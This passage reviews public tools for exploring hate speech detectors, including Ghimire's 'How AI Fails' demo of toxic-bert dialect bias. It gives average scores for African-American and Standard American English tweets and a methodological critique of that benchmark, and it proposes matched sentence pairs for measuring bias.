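Other public tools let people explore detectors without modeling the user's opinions. *An Interactive Exploratory Tool for the Task of Hate Speech Detection* (McMillan-Major, Paullada and Jernite, 2022) presents interactive modules about English hate speech datasets and models. The modules let people investigate the definitions and decisions behind the technology, so that communities can defend their interests when moderation harms them. This information is missing from IndieLabel, where an auditor can see that a detector flags reclaimed slurs but not how the people who made its dataset defined hate speech. The modules are for both people with technical knowledge and people who know the context, and the two groups can learn from each other.

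*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) presents a simpler tool for teaching people about dialect bias. The user types a sentence or picks an example and sees six scores from toxic-bert, an open detector trained on the same Jigsaw competition data as RECAST's detector. Moving a slider that sets the threshold changes the verdict but not the scores, so the user can see which part of the decision comes from the model and which from whoever set the threshold.

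One example is "That [IDENTITY] guy is pointing a gun at that lady." The sentence scores 0.68 with "Christian" in the gap and 0.90 with "Muslim". At a threshold of 0.70, the detector flags only the "Muslim" version. It would flag both at 0.5 and neither at 0.95, so a biased score leads to unequal treatment of a particular pair only at some thresholds.

Ghimire also measured the detector's behaviour on 20,000 tweets, half in African-American English and half in Standard American English. These are some of the average scores:

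| Score | African-American English | Standard American English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 |
| Obscene | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
| Identity hate | 0.0458 | 0.0052 | 8.7 |

The identity-hate ratio is the largest but the least alarming in practice, because both averages are far below any normal threshold, so the toxicity scores matter more. Ghimire found that the detector flagged a larger share of the African-American English tweets at every threshold except the two extremes, and concluded that no threshold would be fair.

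The averages also don't show how uneven the scores are. The median toxicity score for the African-American English tweets was only about 0.05, but their average was 0.279, so the higher-scoring half must have averaged about 0.5 or more. A speaker of the dialect could post many comments without trouble and then have several flagged.

Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless without having anyone check them. If one set contained more real insults or swearing, its average should have been higher, and the difference between the averages would overstate the bias. The dialect labels are also doubtful. They came from another model, which classified the abbreviation "Smh" (shaking my head) on its own as African-American English with 90% confidence.

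The benchmark therefore doesn't support Ghimire's statement that the detector punishes people for saying "the exact same thing" in another dialect, because the two sets contain different tweets. Earlier research makes some bias very likely, but measuring it requires matched sentences. The tool already offers a few, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying". Speakers of the dialect could write several hundred more pairs and confirm that both versions are harmless and natural. Any consistent difference in scores would then come from the wording. A developer could run the same pairs on every new version of the detector.
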